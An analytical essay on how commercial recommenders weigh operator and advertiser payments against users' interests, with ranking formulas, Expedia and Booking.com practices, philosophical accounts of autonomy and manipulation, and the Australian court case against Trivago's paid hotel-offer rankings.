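# Recommendations that serve someone else: third-party interests and the user's autonomy

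## How recommenders rank options and whose interests enter the ranking

A recommender is software that selects or ranks options for a person, such as hotels on a booking site, posts in a social media feed, or the one product a chatbot suggests. People rely on recommenders because no one can look through a million items, and they tend to assume that the first option is there because it suits them. That is often true, but the company that runs the recommender, its operator, may earn more from some choices than from others. The operator then has a conflict of interest, because it can gain by recommending an option that is worse for the user. Advertisers and sellers also have stakes in the outcome. A third-party interest is the interest of anyone other than the user, including the operator.

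### From candidates to a ranked list

Most recommenders gather candidates, predict a value for each, sort them and show a few. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (Lu, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) describes this process at a large, unnamed online marketplace. When a shopper opens an item's page, a strip of sponsored items appears below the item. The sellers of these sponsored items pay the marketplace an extra fee on each sale. To fill the strip, the software collects up to 500 candidates, some from the same category and some that match the shopper's browsing and purchase history. A statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the shopper is to buy each one. The software turns those estimates into scores, sorts by score and fills at most 50 slots, and it has to do all of this within about a tenth of a second.

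A social media feed has the same basic structure. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. The software collects posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the network, then removes duplicates and posts by blocked authors. For each remaining post, it predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including a like, reply, share, block or report. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals.

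Both systems predict an action, a purchase or a click, and treat it as a sign of value. But people's actions don't always reflect what they value. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* that a person who reliably picks sugary snacks over fruit will get more snack recommendations, even if that person also cares about their health.

### A score with a payment in it

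The simplest way to add a third-party interest to a ranking is to add a term to the score:

score = u + λp

Here u is the predicted value of the option to the user, p is what the operator receives if the user takes it, and λ (lambda) is the weight the operator puts on payment. When λ is zero, the ranking depends only on the user's predicted interests.

In an invented example, hotel offer A has u = 7 and p = 4, and hotel offer B has u = 9 and p = 1, so B is better for the user and A is better for the operator.

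| λ | Score of A | Score of B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | B |
| 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 | B |
| 2/3 | 9.67 | 9.67 | tie |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | A |

A overtakes B once λ exceeds 2/3, because B leads by 2 in value to the user (u) and A leads by 3 in payment (p). In general, the offer that is better for the user loses first place once λ exceeds the gap in u divided by the gap in p, so two offers that suit the user almost equally well swap places at a tiny λ. If A's value were 8.9 instead of 7, any λ above about 0.03 would put it first.

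By the same algebra, A can outrank B only if the user's loss in predicted value is smaller than λ times the difference in payment. If λ is small and the operator's predictions are right, the user can lose only a little on any one choice.

The user sees the order but not λ. Someone who finds A above B cannot tell whether A ranks higher because it suits them better or because it pays better, since the screen would look the same either way. Publishing the formula is of limited help. X's description of its feed gives the weighted sum without the values of the weights, and platforms change such weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes about an earlier release.

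Working systems use similar formulas. Nguyen, Dines and Krasnodebski (2017), in *A Multi-Objective Learning to re-Rank Approach to Optimize Online Marketplaces*, describe one for the travel company Expedia, where they worked. A hotel's expected commission is the probability of a booking times the price times the commission rate. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of three terms, one each for the consumer, the hotel and Expedia, which the operator can weight separately. They tested two ways of setting the weights on 1.5 million hotel searches from 2016 and compared the results with a ranking based on consumer preference alone, using a standard measure of how near the top of the first ten results the valuable items appear. Both new rankings scored 16.7% higher on Expedia's margin, but on customers' clicks and bookings they scored 8.7% lower with the older method and 5.9% lower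 with the new one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the results on the same data they used for training, so the exact size of the trade-off is not very reliable. They also note that consumers are generally unaware of the commission.

The marketplace that Lu and colleagues studied scored each item by multiplying the chance of a purchase by the price and by a combined rate. That rate was the ordinary commission of 3% to 15%, plus a weight w times the extra fee the seller had offered, with w playing the role of λ. Multiplying by the chance of a purchase also limits the effect of payment, which the simple formula does not do, since an item nobody will buy scores zero however much its seller offers.

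Lu and colleagues replaced this score with a floor. Their software looks for the ranking that earns the most among those whose total relevance reaches a set share of the maximum possible. (Relevance again means the predicted chance of a purchase.) If the two hotels compete for one slot, a floor of 95% requires a value of at least 8.55, so B gets the slot whatever A pays. A floor of 75% requires only 6.75, so A qualifies and wins because it pays more. The software still sorts by a weighted sum, but for each page visit it works out how heavily relevance must count for the ranking to meet the floor. The operator fixes in advance the largest loss of relevance it will accept, and λ adjusts to fit.

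In a 19-day field test covering 329.3 million visits, the floor raised revenue by 1.80% and purchases by 1.55% compared with the old score, while the average price paid was no higher. So the earlier weighting, which engineers had tuned for a long time, had been costing the marketplace money and showing shoppers less relevant items, rather than trading relevance for revenue. Shoppers bought more under the floor, but the test can't show that they were better off.

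*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022), an analysis of Expedia data, also shows a heavy overlap between raising the platform's revenue and making consumers better off. It compares several rankings with a random order. A ranking designed to maximise revenue raised consumer welfare, a dollar measure of how much better off people are, by an average of 8 cents. A ranking designed for consumer welfare raised it by 11 cents and also raised revenue by 5.88%. Much of what a good ranking does, then, is find hotels that people want to book, which benefits both the platform and consumers, and their interests conflict in the rest of what it does.

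### Admission, order, wording and default

Payment can affect a recommendation without changing any option's score, because someone decides which options are eligible before ranking starts. Booking.com explains in *How we work* (2025) that it displays only properties that have a contract with it. Hotels without a contract are never ranked, and the user can't tell from the list that they are missing.

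Order matters mainly because it determines which options people look at. *The Power of Rankings* draws on a field experiment in which Expedia showed some visitors hotels in random order. Position affected which hotels people examined, but had no effect on which of those they bought. A low-ranked hotel loses sales because few people open its page, so a payment that pushes it down the list affects the user's choice before they compare any hotels.

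Operators also sell positions outright. According to Expedia's *How our sort order works*, a listing that pays for a set position carries an "Ad" label. A listing can also rise by paying a higher commission, without buying a set position. Expedia says it considers what it earns when it orders properties "with similar offers", and its Accelerator programme lets hotels temporarily raise their payment in return for more visibility. Hostelworld describes the same practice in nearly the same words. Under the formula, we would expect to see the effect among similar offers, because a small λ reorders near-ties but not options separated by large gaps. Expedia also says that it does not move airlines up for paying more, so one operator can set λ above zero in one ranking and at zero in another.

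Platforms can label recommendations in ways that give users a reason to choose them but don't mention payment. Booking.com's default order is called "Our top picks", or "Popularity" in the app. According to the company, clicks and bookings often weigh heavily in this order, but the commission a property pays can also influence it. A thumbs-up badge marks members of a partner programme who pay a higher commission. Lu and colleagues report that other marketplaces present sponsored listings under headings such as "you might also like".

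The default order has an advantage over the alternatives because users see it unless they choose another. Booking.com lets users switch from its default, "Our top picks", to sorting by price, distance or review score, and then uses the factors behind the default only to break ties. The company doesn't publish weights for those factors and says their importance varies from case to case.

### Multistakeholder recommendation

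Computer scientists use the term "multistakeholder recommendation" for systems built to weigh the interests of users, sellers and the operator together. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) defines it by contrast with the textbook recommender, which scores items only by the user's predicted preference. A multistakeholder recommender's score represents the interests of several parties, so it can rank A over B even when it predicts that the user prefers B, as happens in the hotel example once λ passes 2/3.

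Recommenders can have legitimate reasons for giving up the guarantee. If a job site recommends the same vacancy to every suitable applicant, each of them faces more competition, so the site may serve them all better by spreading its recommendations across vacancies. A marketplace may want to give new sellers some exposure. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi include society at large among the stakeholders, because recommendations can spread misinformation or send crowds into a nature reserve. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) adds parties upstream and downstream of the transaction.

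A recommender can weigh several interests without treating each as an end in itself. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) states that the system owner is ultimately "the one whose utility should be maximized", and counts customer satisfaction as part of that utility. On this view, the user's interests matter to the ranking to the extent that unhappy users are bad for business.

Milano and colleagues defend the multistakeholder approach partly because it is more candid. Shops already tilt their recommendations towards slow-selling stock, and the textbook model treats this as an unexplained "bias". Writing the shop's interest into the objective at least lets people debate how much weight it should get. That helps engineers and auditors, but it changes nothing for users unless the operator also tells them about it.

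### Three sources of third-party interest

An outside party may pay the recommender. For example, a hotel pays commission, a seller pays for a sponsored listing, and a restaurant pays the reservation service OpenTable for each booking. The formula describes this case most directly, because p is the money someone pays in connection with a particular option. This case is also the easiest to disclose, because there is a specific payment to report.

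An operator may recommend its own products. A shop may sell its own brand alongside others, and a streaming service may make some of the films it suggests. No one pays for these recommendations, so there is no sponsor for a "sponsored" label to refer to. In the formula, p becomes the extra profit the operator keeps when the user chooses its product.

*A business model that sells attention.* *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), a survey of 135 papers, describes how an operator's source of income shapes what its recommender optimises. A shop that earns from sales has reason to steer customers towards profitable items. A video site that earns from advertising has reason to maximise clicks, because they lead to more advertisement views. Nobody need have paid for any particular video, so p can be zero for every item on the list. The operator's interest enters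 through u instead, because the operator trains the recommender to predict engagement (clicks, replies, viewing time) and treats the prediction as the user's own preference. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that content and advertisements often come from separate recommenders with different objectives. X also uses a separate module to place advertisements. Removing every advertisement from such a feed would not change the order of the posts.

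Subscriptions weaken the incentive to increase viewing time without removing it. A service whose only income is subscription fees earns nothing extra from another hour of viewing, but engaged customers are less likely to cancel.

### A bad purchase and a loss of autonomy

People are autonomous when they make choices according to their own reasons and values. A recommender can support autonomy by filtering out options the user would never want, or interfere with it by letting someone else's reasons decide a choice the user believes is their own.

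In *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) distinguish inaccurate recommendations from encroachments on autonomy. An inaccurate recommendation lowers the user's utility because the user ends up with something less good than they could have had. The paper classes encroachment on autonomy as a violation of rights, which can occur without any loss of utility.

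The hotel example shows that a user can have one of the complaints without the other. If the operator sets λ at zero and recommends B in good faith, and B turns out to be above a nightclub, the user has made a bad purchase and may want a refund, but nobody has put other reasons in place of theirs. If the operator instead sets λ at 1 and presents A as its top pick for this user, who books it and by luck has a lovely stay, there is nothing to refund, but the user can still object that they asked which hotel suited them and got an answer to a different question. A small λ limits how much the user can lose on a booking but does not answer this objection. How serious the objection is when the influence is slight depends on the account of autonomy one accepts.

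The survey by De Biasio and colleagues describes a recommender, proposed by Hosanagar, that favours profitable items while the customer trusts it. When trust drops below a threshold, it switches to the most relevant items until trust recovers. In a later online study, this approach brought in more revenue than a conventional recommender. In the formula, λ goes up when the customer trusts the recommender and so is least likely to check its recommendations.

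## When a recommendation fails to respect autonomy

A traveller who books a site's top pick and enjoys the stay may still have a complaint if the hotel came first because it pays a higher commission. Whether the site has wronged the traveller depends on what autonomy requires, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, every account of autonomy is an attempt to distinguish influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers widely agree about extreme cases such as brainwashing and addiction, but their accounts give different answers about a paid place in a hotel list, which is far less extreme.

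### Four accounts of autonomy

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Someone may want a cigarette but also want not to be moved by that craving. Roughly, people act autonomously when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by, even if it looks foolish to others. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, apply several such accounts to recommenders. They call these accounts internalist because the test is whether an action fits the person's own motives.

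The traveller passes Frankfurt's test. They wanted a quiet room near the sea and were content to want it, and the commission changed only their belief about which hotel would satisfy that wish. Someone who stays up until two in the morning watching recommended videos may wish they didn't want the next one, and would then fail the test even if nobody had paid to have the videos recommended.

Gerald Dworkin added the condition that a person's approval of their own motives counts only if it has "procedural independence", meaning that deception, manipulation or something similar did not produce it. Under this condition, the hidden commission matters again. The traveller was happy to follow the site's top pick because they mistook it for a judgement about what suited them, and the site let them think so.

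Dworkin's condition responds to a weakness in Frankfurt's account, which is that a recommender can help produce the endorsement. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe how recommenders assign people to categories and then keep showing them what the category predicts, until someone may come to see themselves as a fan of a genre that meant little to them before. If they now endorse the taste, Frankfurt would not object. Dworkin might object, but he would then need a way to tell which histories disqualify a taste, since every taste has a history.

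John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of moral responsibility based on whether a person's conduct follows the reasons there actually are. Bonicalzi and colleagues use it as an account of autonomy, in which people act autonomously when they grasp the relevant reasons and would choose differently if those reasons were different. The contrast with Frankfurt reflects a wider split that Reath (1998) describes in *Autonomy, ethical*. Some philosophers accept any values as long as a person holds them independently, while others require the capacity to revise one's values in the light of objective ones.

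On this account, the harm of a paid ranking is a matter of degree. If payment decides the order, the order doesn't respond to the traveller's reasons, so a traveller who relies on it doesn't respond to them either. But if a site gives payment only a tiny weight, payment changes the order only among options that are nearly tied, where the traveller has little reason to prefer one over another.

Recommenders can also make people more responsive to reasons. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that removing irrelevant options from a list can help an overwhelmed user reason better about the rest. They decline to choose between the two families of accounts because, they argue, ordinary self-government involves both acting on motives one recognises as one's own and responding to reasons.

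Frankfurt's account and Fischer and Ravizza's both focus on an individual making a decision. Catriona Mackenzie, Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana, who defend relational accounts, argue that autonomy also depends on social surroundings and the opportunities they offer. On Oshana's version, someone whose life is run by other people is not autonomous, even if they are sincerely content. In the traveller's case, this shifts attention from the booking to the market. If every booking site leaves out hotels that refuse its terms, the traveller can endorse their own motives and reason well, and still be choosing only from what the sites have decided to offer. Because everyone chooses from options that others have shaped, a relational account needs some threshold for how narrow or lopsided the options must be before autonomy suffers.

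In his work on political freedom, Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. A slave is therefore unfree even under a kind master. Similarly, an operator that keeps λ at zero today can raise it tonight without its users knowing or having any say. On this view, users have a complaint even before any payment has affected a ranking, and a long record of good recommendations doesn't answer it. The complaint is more serious when the operator is harder to leave. A traveller can switch to a better booking site in a minute, if one exists, but leaving a social network that all one's friends use is much harder.

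### Being autonomous and being treated as autonomous

These accounts mostly concern what it takes for a person to choose autonomously. Bonicalzi and colleagues call this descriptive autonomy and distinguish it from normative autonomy, the right to be treated as someone who makes their own choices. They trace this right to Kant and Mill, and find it in medical ethics and the European Union's data protection law. A person needs the general capacities for autonomous choice to have the right, but doesn't lose it when those capacities occasionally fail.

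Two cases illustrate the difference between descriptive and normative autonomy. In the first, someone targets users with fake news, which prevents them from making an informed decision. This harms their descriptive autonomy, but they are still entitled to normative autonomy. In the second, a company designs a website to mislead visitors, but the visitors are experienced enough not to fall for it. The company has violated their normative autonomy without harming their descriptive autonomy.

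The first case is weaker evidence than it might seem, because whoever targeted the users with false stories has surely infringed their right, even though they still have it. A cleaner example would be a feed whose operator has no stake in the matter and passes on a false report it could not have caught. Its readers decide on bad information, although no one targeted them.

In the second case, an operator can't defend a deceptive or manipulative paid recommendation by showing that it failed. Bonicalzi and colleagues hold that an operator fails to respect users' autonomy simply by designing the recommender so that deception or manipulation could succeed. An operator who presents paid placements as personal advice therefore wrongs even the traveller who notices and scrolls past.

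The two kinds of autonomy therefore require different evidence. An experiment in which a payment shifts users' choices is evidence about descriptive autonomy. An internal email in which a manager explains why the company chose a misleading label is evidence about normative autonomy, even if the label fooled nobody.

### Hidden influence and careless influence

Many complaints about recommenders use the word "manipulation", and the remedy depends on how the word is defined. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Persuasion offers people reasons and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases they know what is going on. By this definition, an undisclosed commission is a clear candidate for manipulation, and a label that users notice and understand would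 remedy it.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. One of Klenk's examples is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products, and they begin to influence her even though she knows exactly why she is seeing them. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can reply that this is pressure or temptation rather than manipulation, since Zaire can take the advertisers' motives into account. Intuitions about such examples probably won't settle the disagreement.

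Klenk's other argument is stronger. If manipulation has to be hidden, an influence stops being manipulation when the target sees through it. A car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would then be manipulating the customer only if the customer failed to notice. Klenk thinks this puts the responsibility in the wrong place and would encourage governments to educate the public when they should restrain the manipulators. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid the problem. Klenk says that some people who think manipulation must be hidden reject this definition, but it seems a reasonable standard for judging an operator's conduct, and it fits the point that a failed trick can still violate normative autonomy.

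Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and they disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for doing so. Someone can be careless in this way and still care about the person's welfare, so a loving parent can manipulate a small child. Klenk doesn't assume that manipulation is always wrong.

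An operator that ranks a feed by predicted clicks fits this definition well. It wants users to stay and uses whatever arrangement of posts keeps them there, whether or not the posts give them a reason to stay. The operator can do this openly, so disclosure alone would not solve the problem. But the definition is broad. A hotel list ordered by predicted clicks may also be careless in Klenk's sense, even if no commission is involved. The definition doesn't identify what is special about serving a third party, and explaining when careless influence wrongs someone requires a separate moral theory.

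Under a third definition, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. In *Recommender Systems*, Genovesi, Kaesling and Robbins describe a case that fits this definition, in which booking platforms push users to hurry so as not to lose a room. If the room really is about to go, the platform hasn't hidden anything or lied, but it has still discouraged the user from thinking. Klenk objects that plenty of harmless influences don't engage reflection either. Hiding an influence and bypassing someone's judgement can occur separately, so checking for each is safer than relying on one definition of manipulation.

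### Software whose goal differs from the user's

These definitions suggest a manipulator with a purpose, but a recommender can learn to steer people in ways that no one planned. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe a program that earns a reward when the user does something, such as clicking or buying, and updates its model of the user after each response. They model the user as someone who picks the action with the highest expected utility:

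EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here a is an action open to the user, P(s | a) is how likely the user thinks a is to lead to outcome s, and U(a, s) is how much the user values that result. The sum runs over all possible outcomes. People take shortcuts instead of doing this calculation, and a program can exploit those shortcuts too. Each type of influence that Burr and colleagues distinguish affects a different part of the decision.

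| Influence | What it works on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | the actions available | a promotional video that the user can't skip |
| Deception | beliefs about what an action will bring | a headline that misdescribes the article |
| Trading | what is on offer, to the benefit of both sides | an article that the reader values and the site earns from |
| Nudging | the user's mental shortcuts | social pressure to share a story |
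| Long-term change | the user's beliefs (P) or values (U) themselves | a one-sided diet of news, or a compulsive habit |

An honest commercial recommender trades with the user. It still doesn't adopt the user's goals as its own, because serving the user is only a means to its reward. This makes little difference as long as the same recommendations serve both goals. Milano and colleagues mention a case where the goals conflict, in which a dating platform loses a customer by introducing them to their perfect match.

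The program can observe that a user clicked but not why. Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini trained a model on the most-clicked stories of six news outlets, including the BBC. Using only headlines and short descriptions, the model predicted better than chance which of two stories readers would prefer. The researchers then used it to score the content of 33 outlets. Three British tabloids, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun*, ranked above the BBC on the preferences the model had inferred from BBC readers. Burr and colleagues suggest that such programs learn what users "cannot resist" rather than what they really want. The experiment is consistent with that but can't establish it, because it measured only clicks and nobody asked the readers whether they were glad to have clicked. The gap between what people say they want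 and what their behaviour suggests is central to the dispute over social media feeds.

Burr and colleagues also thought that repeated rewards might change what users value in the long term, as in addiction, but they judged that the evidence available in 2018 was not enough to settle the question.

Definitions of manipulation that require intent are hard to apply to a program that discovers a weakness by trial and error, because no engineer may have decided to exploit anything. This is less of a problem once the operator sees the results. If a company knows that its recommender works by wearing people down and leaves it running, it has made a choice, and one can ask whether that choice respects the users.

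### Measuring respect for autonomy with a questionnaire

Engineers have standard measures of fairness and privacy but none of respect for autonomy, so it is easy to leave out of a design. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) proposes taking a measure from self-determination theory, a psychological theory that treats autonomy as a basic need. The measure is the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a questionnaire published by Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan in 2012. It covers how well people's behaviour fits who they are and what they value (self-congruence), how far they reflect on their own experience (interest-taking), and how susceptible they are to control by others or by internal pressure.

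The index measures a trait of individuals, but Varshney proposes averaging the scores over a recommender's users to assess the recommender itself. Others have used the index in this way to assess new technologies for older adults. The averaged scores could then guide the design of recommenders, for instance by training them on human feedback. Varshney's position paper argues for such a measure but reports no trial on a recommender.

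A self-report scale is weakest where influence is hidden. If travellers were randomly assigned to two versions of a booking site, one with λ at 0 and the other with λ at 1, the second group would see an ordinary list of hotels with no sign that payment had shaped it. They would have no reason to report feeling less autonomous, so both versions could score the same on the index even though one steers its users.

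People's accounts of their own behaviour are also unreliable. Bonicalzi and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often invent reasons for their choices afterwards, and Burr and colleagues cite a study which found that people often use their smartphones far more than they report. People who misjudge how much they use their phones may well be wrong about what made them pick them up.

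Averaging can also hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose a shopping app draws one user in fifty into compulsive buying and lowers their scores by two points on a five-point scale, while everyone else's stay the same. The average falls by 0.04, which few researchers would notice. A trait score may also be slow to reflect the effect of a single app, since so much else in a person's life influences it. And because the index measures descriptive autonomy, a deceptive design that fools no one leaves it unchanged.

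Training a recommender to raise the score would create another problem, since making users feel in control may be easier than giving them control. A settings page that barely affects the ranking might make them feel in control, and so might a friendly explanation. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that user-friendly explanations can be appealing stories that don't represent what the software does.

The index could still detect pressure that users notice, such as constant prompts and alerts. Researchers would learn more from it if they gave it to users twice, before and after explaining how the ranking worked. A large drop in scores would suggest that users' sense of being in charge had depended on not knowing this.

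### Objections to the complaint

People take friends' advice about hotels and restaurants without thinking it threatens their autonomy, and Bonicalzi and colleagues take seriously the idea that recommenders are simply the online equivalent of word of mouth. Friends also have odd tastes and patchy knowledge, but Genovesi and colleagues observe that people evaluate a personal recommendation using what they know about the situation. A light sleeper can discount a tip from a friend who loves noisy bars, but a traveller who doesn't know that a hotel paid for its position can't take the payment into account. If a friend turned out to have taken a secret commission, most of us would feel used, even if the hotel was good. The comparison with word of mouth therefore defends recommendation in general, but it makes undisclosed payment look worse.

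A more fundamental objection is that context shapes every choice. Psychologists have found many cases where the wording or order of options changes what people choose, and any list of hotels has to put one first. Bonicalzi and colleagues accept that no plausible account of autonomy requires people to be free of all outside influence. Milano and colleagues conclude that framing effects are unavoidable in recommenders, and that auditing and explaining them is more realistic than trying to eliminate them.

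The reply is that recommendations must appear in some order, but that order need not depend on payment. The operator could have set λ at zero. We can ask a company to justify an influence it chose for its own benefit, but it makes no sense to ask this of the weather or the alphabet.

The objection still has some force, because it's often unclear what the user would have chosen without the distortion. Economists sometimes use the term "laundered" preferences for what people would prefer if they were consistent and well informed. Milano and colleagues note that identifying these preferences requires comparing a person's choices under different framings and knowing a lot about what the person understands, and that this is even harder for a recommender with a huge catalogue. Burr and colleagues add that a user may have no single "real" goal to discover. An operator that claims to serve people's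 deeper interests may therefore be imposing its own view of those interests. This is a reason to look for clear cases, where the operator's own data or documents show that it preferred an option it expected to be worse for the user.

Users may consent to all this. They accept the terms, often get the service free, and in many cases know that websites make money somehow. Consent can make some of these recommendations acceptable. For example, a traveller who knows that commission affects the order of a hotel list, and uses it anyway because it is convenient, has little to complain about.

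But people can consent only to what they know about, and they can't learn from a notice that commission "may" affect the ranking whether it decided this one. They also have to be able to refuse. Varshney describes the usual terms as a "take it or leave it" offer, and Genovesi and colleagues say that large technology companies often leave consumers no choice but to agree to the processing of their data if they want the service. Burr and colleagues cite a German antitrust case about whether Facebook had used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms on personal data. The investigators considered whether playing on the fear of social isolation was extortion or a condition that users were free to reject.

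Varshney argues that recommenders evidently deprive users of liberty, in the sense of independence from controlling influences. This is too strong as a general claim, because moving a hotel up two places influences some travellers but controls hardly any. How much the lack of real consent matters depends on how strong the influence is and how hard it is for users to leave.

The last objection is that a recommender may legitimately weigh the welfare of several parties. Milano and colleagues defend systems that do this, and their examples are hard to dismiss. A recommender that shows only proven favourites gathers no evidence about whether a new film is good, so some users have to receive riskier suggestions for the benefit of later users. A shop that recommends the single-use plastic product its customer prefers may add to a harm that affects everyone. It would be odd to require a recommender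 to ignore these effects because one user asked for advice.

In this paper they assess only effects on people's utility and, as they acknowledge, set aside violations of rights. They explain that designers more often build utility assessments into systems, arguably because these are easier to implement, and that their choice is not an endorsement of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Their argument therefore can't show that a ranking respects rights. A commission-based ranking might produce the highest total utility for travellers, hotels and the site together, yet still mislead a traveller who asked which hotel suits them.

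The operator's claims about what it is doing therefore matter a great deal. A marketplace can weigh buyers' interests against sellers' without deceiving anyone if it does so openly. A service that presents its list as advice for a particular user invites that user to rely on it as an adviser, and in some professions a legal duty of loyalty forbids or tightly restricts such trade-offs. Openness isn't always enough, since a platform that people can't avoid could openly balance their interests unfairly. But an operator can weigh several interests and be honest about it, so the legitimacy of weighing them doesn't excuse a failure to be honest.

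### Five questions for the cases

No single account of autonomy settles every case, so the five questions below draw on all of the accounts to identify relevant facts. One bad answer does not always establish a wrong, but the complaint becomes more serious as bad answers add up.

1. **Does the aim diverge from the user's interests?** The best evidence is what the software rewards and how the operator earns its money. Some divergence is normal in commerce. What is good for users can also differ from what they would want on reflection, and then it matters which of the two the recommender neglects.

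2. **Is that hidden?** This depends on what users could see and understand when they made the choice. A statement on a help page that almost nobody opens does little for someone looking at a label that reads "top pick".

3. **Does the influence bypass judgement?** A recommender can give people reasons that they are able to weigh, or it can rely on haste, habit or the assumption that whatever comes first is best. Openly disclosed influence can still work in the second way.

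4. **Can the user refuse or leave at reasonable cost?** Pettit's concern about unchecked power and the relational accounts both make this important. The cost may be small, as when a setting changes the order of a list, or large, as when someone would lose touch with friends or can't do their job without the software.

5. **Would the user endorse the influence once it was explained?** Many job seekers might accept a site that spreads vacancies among applicants, and fewer travellers might accept a "top pick" that a hotel paid for. Surveys can help to answer this, as can records of what people do after learning how a ranking works. Both need careful reading, because people get used to things, and someone who has relied on a feed for ten years may approve of it partly because the feed helped to form their tastes.

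## Trivago: hotel offers ranked by what booking sites paid

Trivago is a price comparison site for hotels. It collects prices from booking sites such as Expedia and Booking.com, and sometimes from the hotels, and sends users to whichever site they click on to make the booking. In August 2018 Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Trivago over its Australian website. The case covered December 2016 to September 2019 and brought the ranking software, the fees and the click data before a court, which rarely happens.

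Trivago was choosing among offers for the same hotel, and these differed mostly in price. Anyone with the data could therefore check whether it had highlighted a worse offer, which would be harder to check for a choice between two hotels.

### How an offer reached the top position

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the trial judgment by Justice Moshinsky, describes what users saw. Beside each hotel, one offer stood in large green type with white space around it and a green "View Deal" button. The court called this the Top Position Offer. Three other offers appeared in smaller type to its left, and the rest sat behind a button marked "More Deals". Trivago's software chose the green offer in four steps:

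1. Each booking site bid an amount that it would pay Trivago whenever a user clicked on its offer, whether or not the user then booked. This is the cost per click.
2. The software removed every offer whose bid fell below a minimum set by Trivago, and every offer with too little expected revenue for Trivago. A removed offer appeared nowhere on the site, even if it was the cheapest.
3. The software multiplied each remaining bid by a "priority modifier", which depended heavily on a score for the booking site's web page.
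4. It combined the adjusted bid with the offer's price and some other inputs, such as the hotel's past click rate, into a composite score. The offer with the highest score went on top.

Trivago's score for a hotel offer included what the booking site paid, and the site also had to pay a fee for the offer to be considered. The score did not include anything about the room or its terms, so an offer got no credit for free breakfast or free cancellation.

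The two sides disagreed about how much the fee affected which offer won. The ACCC's expert, the data analyst Victor Bajanov, trained a model to predict which offers had won. In his model, the fee accounted for 52.9% to 59.2% of the result and the price for about 1%. Trivago's expert, the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes, varied the inputs to Trivago's own formula and recorded which offer came out on top. By his method, the price accounted for 45.5% to 60.0% and the fee for 33.8% to 44.8%.

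Parkes explained the gap with an analogy. If nobody rents the overpriced apartments in a neighbourhood, all the rented ones will cost about the same. A model of tenants' choices will then show an effect of natural light but not of rent, even though rent matters so much to tenants that they have already ruled out the overpriced apartments. In the same way, competition had pushed the serious offers to similar prices, and the fee acted as a tie-breaker among them, as payment does in the formula when λ is small.

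The judge held that the two methods addressed different questions and didn't choose between them, because the fee was "a very significant factor" under either method. The ACCC went further in its January 2020 press release, saying that the rankings were based "primarily" on what booking sites would pay, which the court did not find. The experts did agree that when a more expensive offer beat the cheapest one, the difference in fees explained the result better than any other factor. These listings matter most to the complaint, and in 95.9% of them the winning offer had the higher fee.

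They also agreed that a more expensive offer took the top position over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. That figure comes from three dates between December 2017 and April 2018, in four cities, and it counts cheaper offers that Trivago had hidden as well as those it displayed. In nearly half of the affected listings, the top offer cost at most 1% more than the cheapest, but in about one in nine of all listings it cost over 10% more. The judge pointed out that "tie-breaker" is a fair description when the difference is that small but a poor one when it exceeds 10%.

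### What Trivago earned and what users lost

The penalty judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), has figures for the whole period from 1 December 2016 to 13 September 2019. Users clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times, and 93% of those clicks went to the top offer. About 57 million clicks went to top offers that were not the cheapest for that hotel. The sums of money are easy to confuse:

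| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A$178 million | All click fees from the Australian website |
| A$92 million | Fees from clicks on top offers that were not the cheapest |
| A$53–58 million | The part of that A$92 million that Trivago would have lost if the same users had clicked on the cheapest offer |
| A$37.0 million | What users overpaid on bookings made through those clicks, before cancellations |
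| About A$30 million | The same overpayment after refunds for cancelled bookings |

The ACCC announced in April 2022 that Trivago had admitted receiving about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. According to the judgment, those fees came to A$92 million, which was at most A$58 million more than Trivago would have received from clicks on the cheapest offers. The lower estimate of the difference, A$53 million, assumes that users would have picked the offer with the highest fee where several tied for cheapest. Trivago received about A$1.70 for each click on a more expensive offer, compared with the roughly 60 to 75 cents it would have received for a click on the cheapest one.

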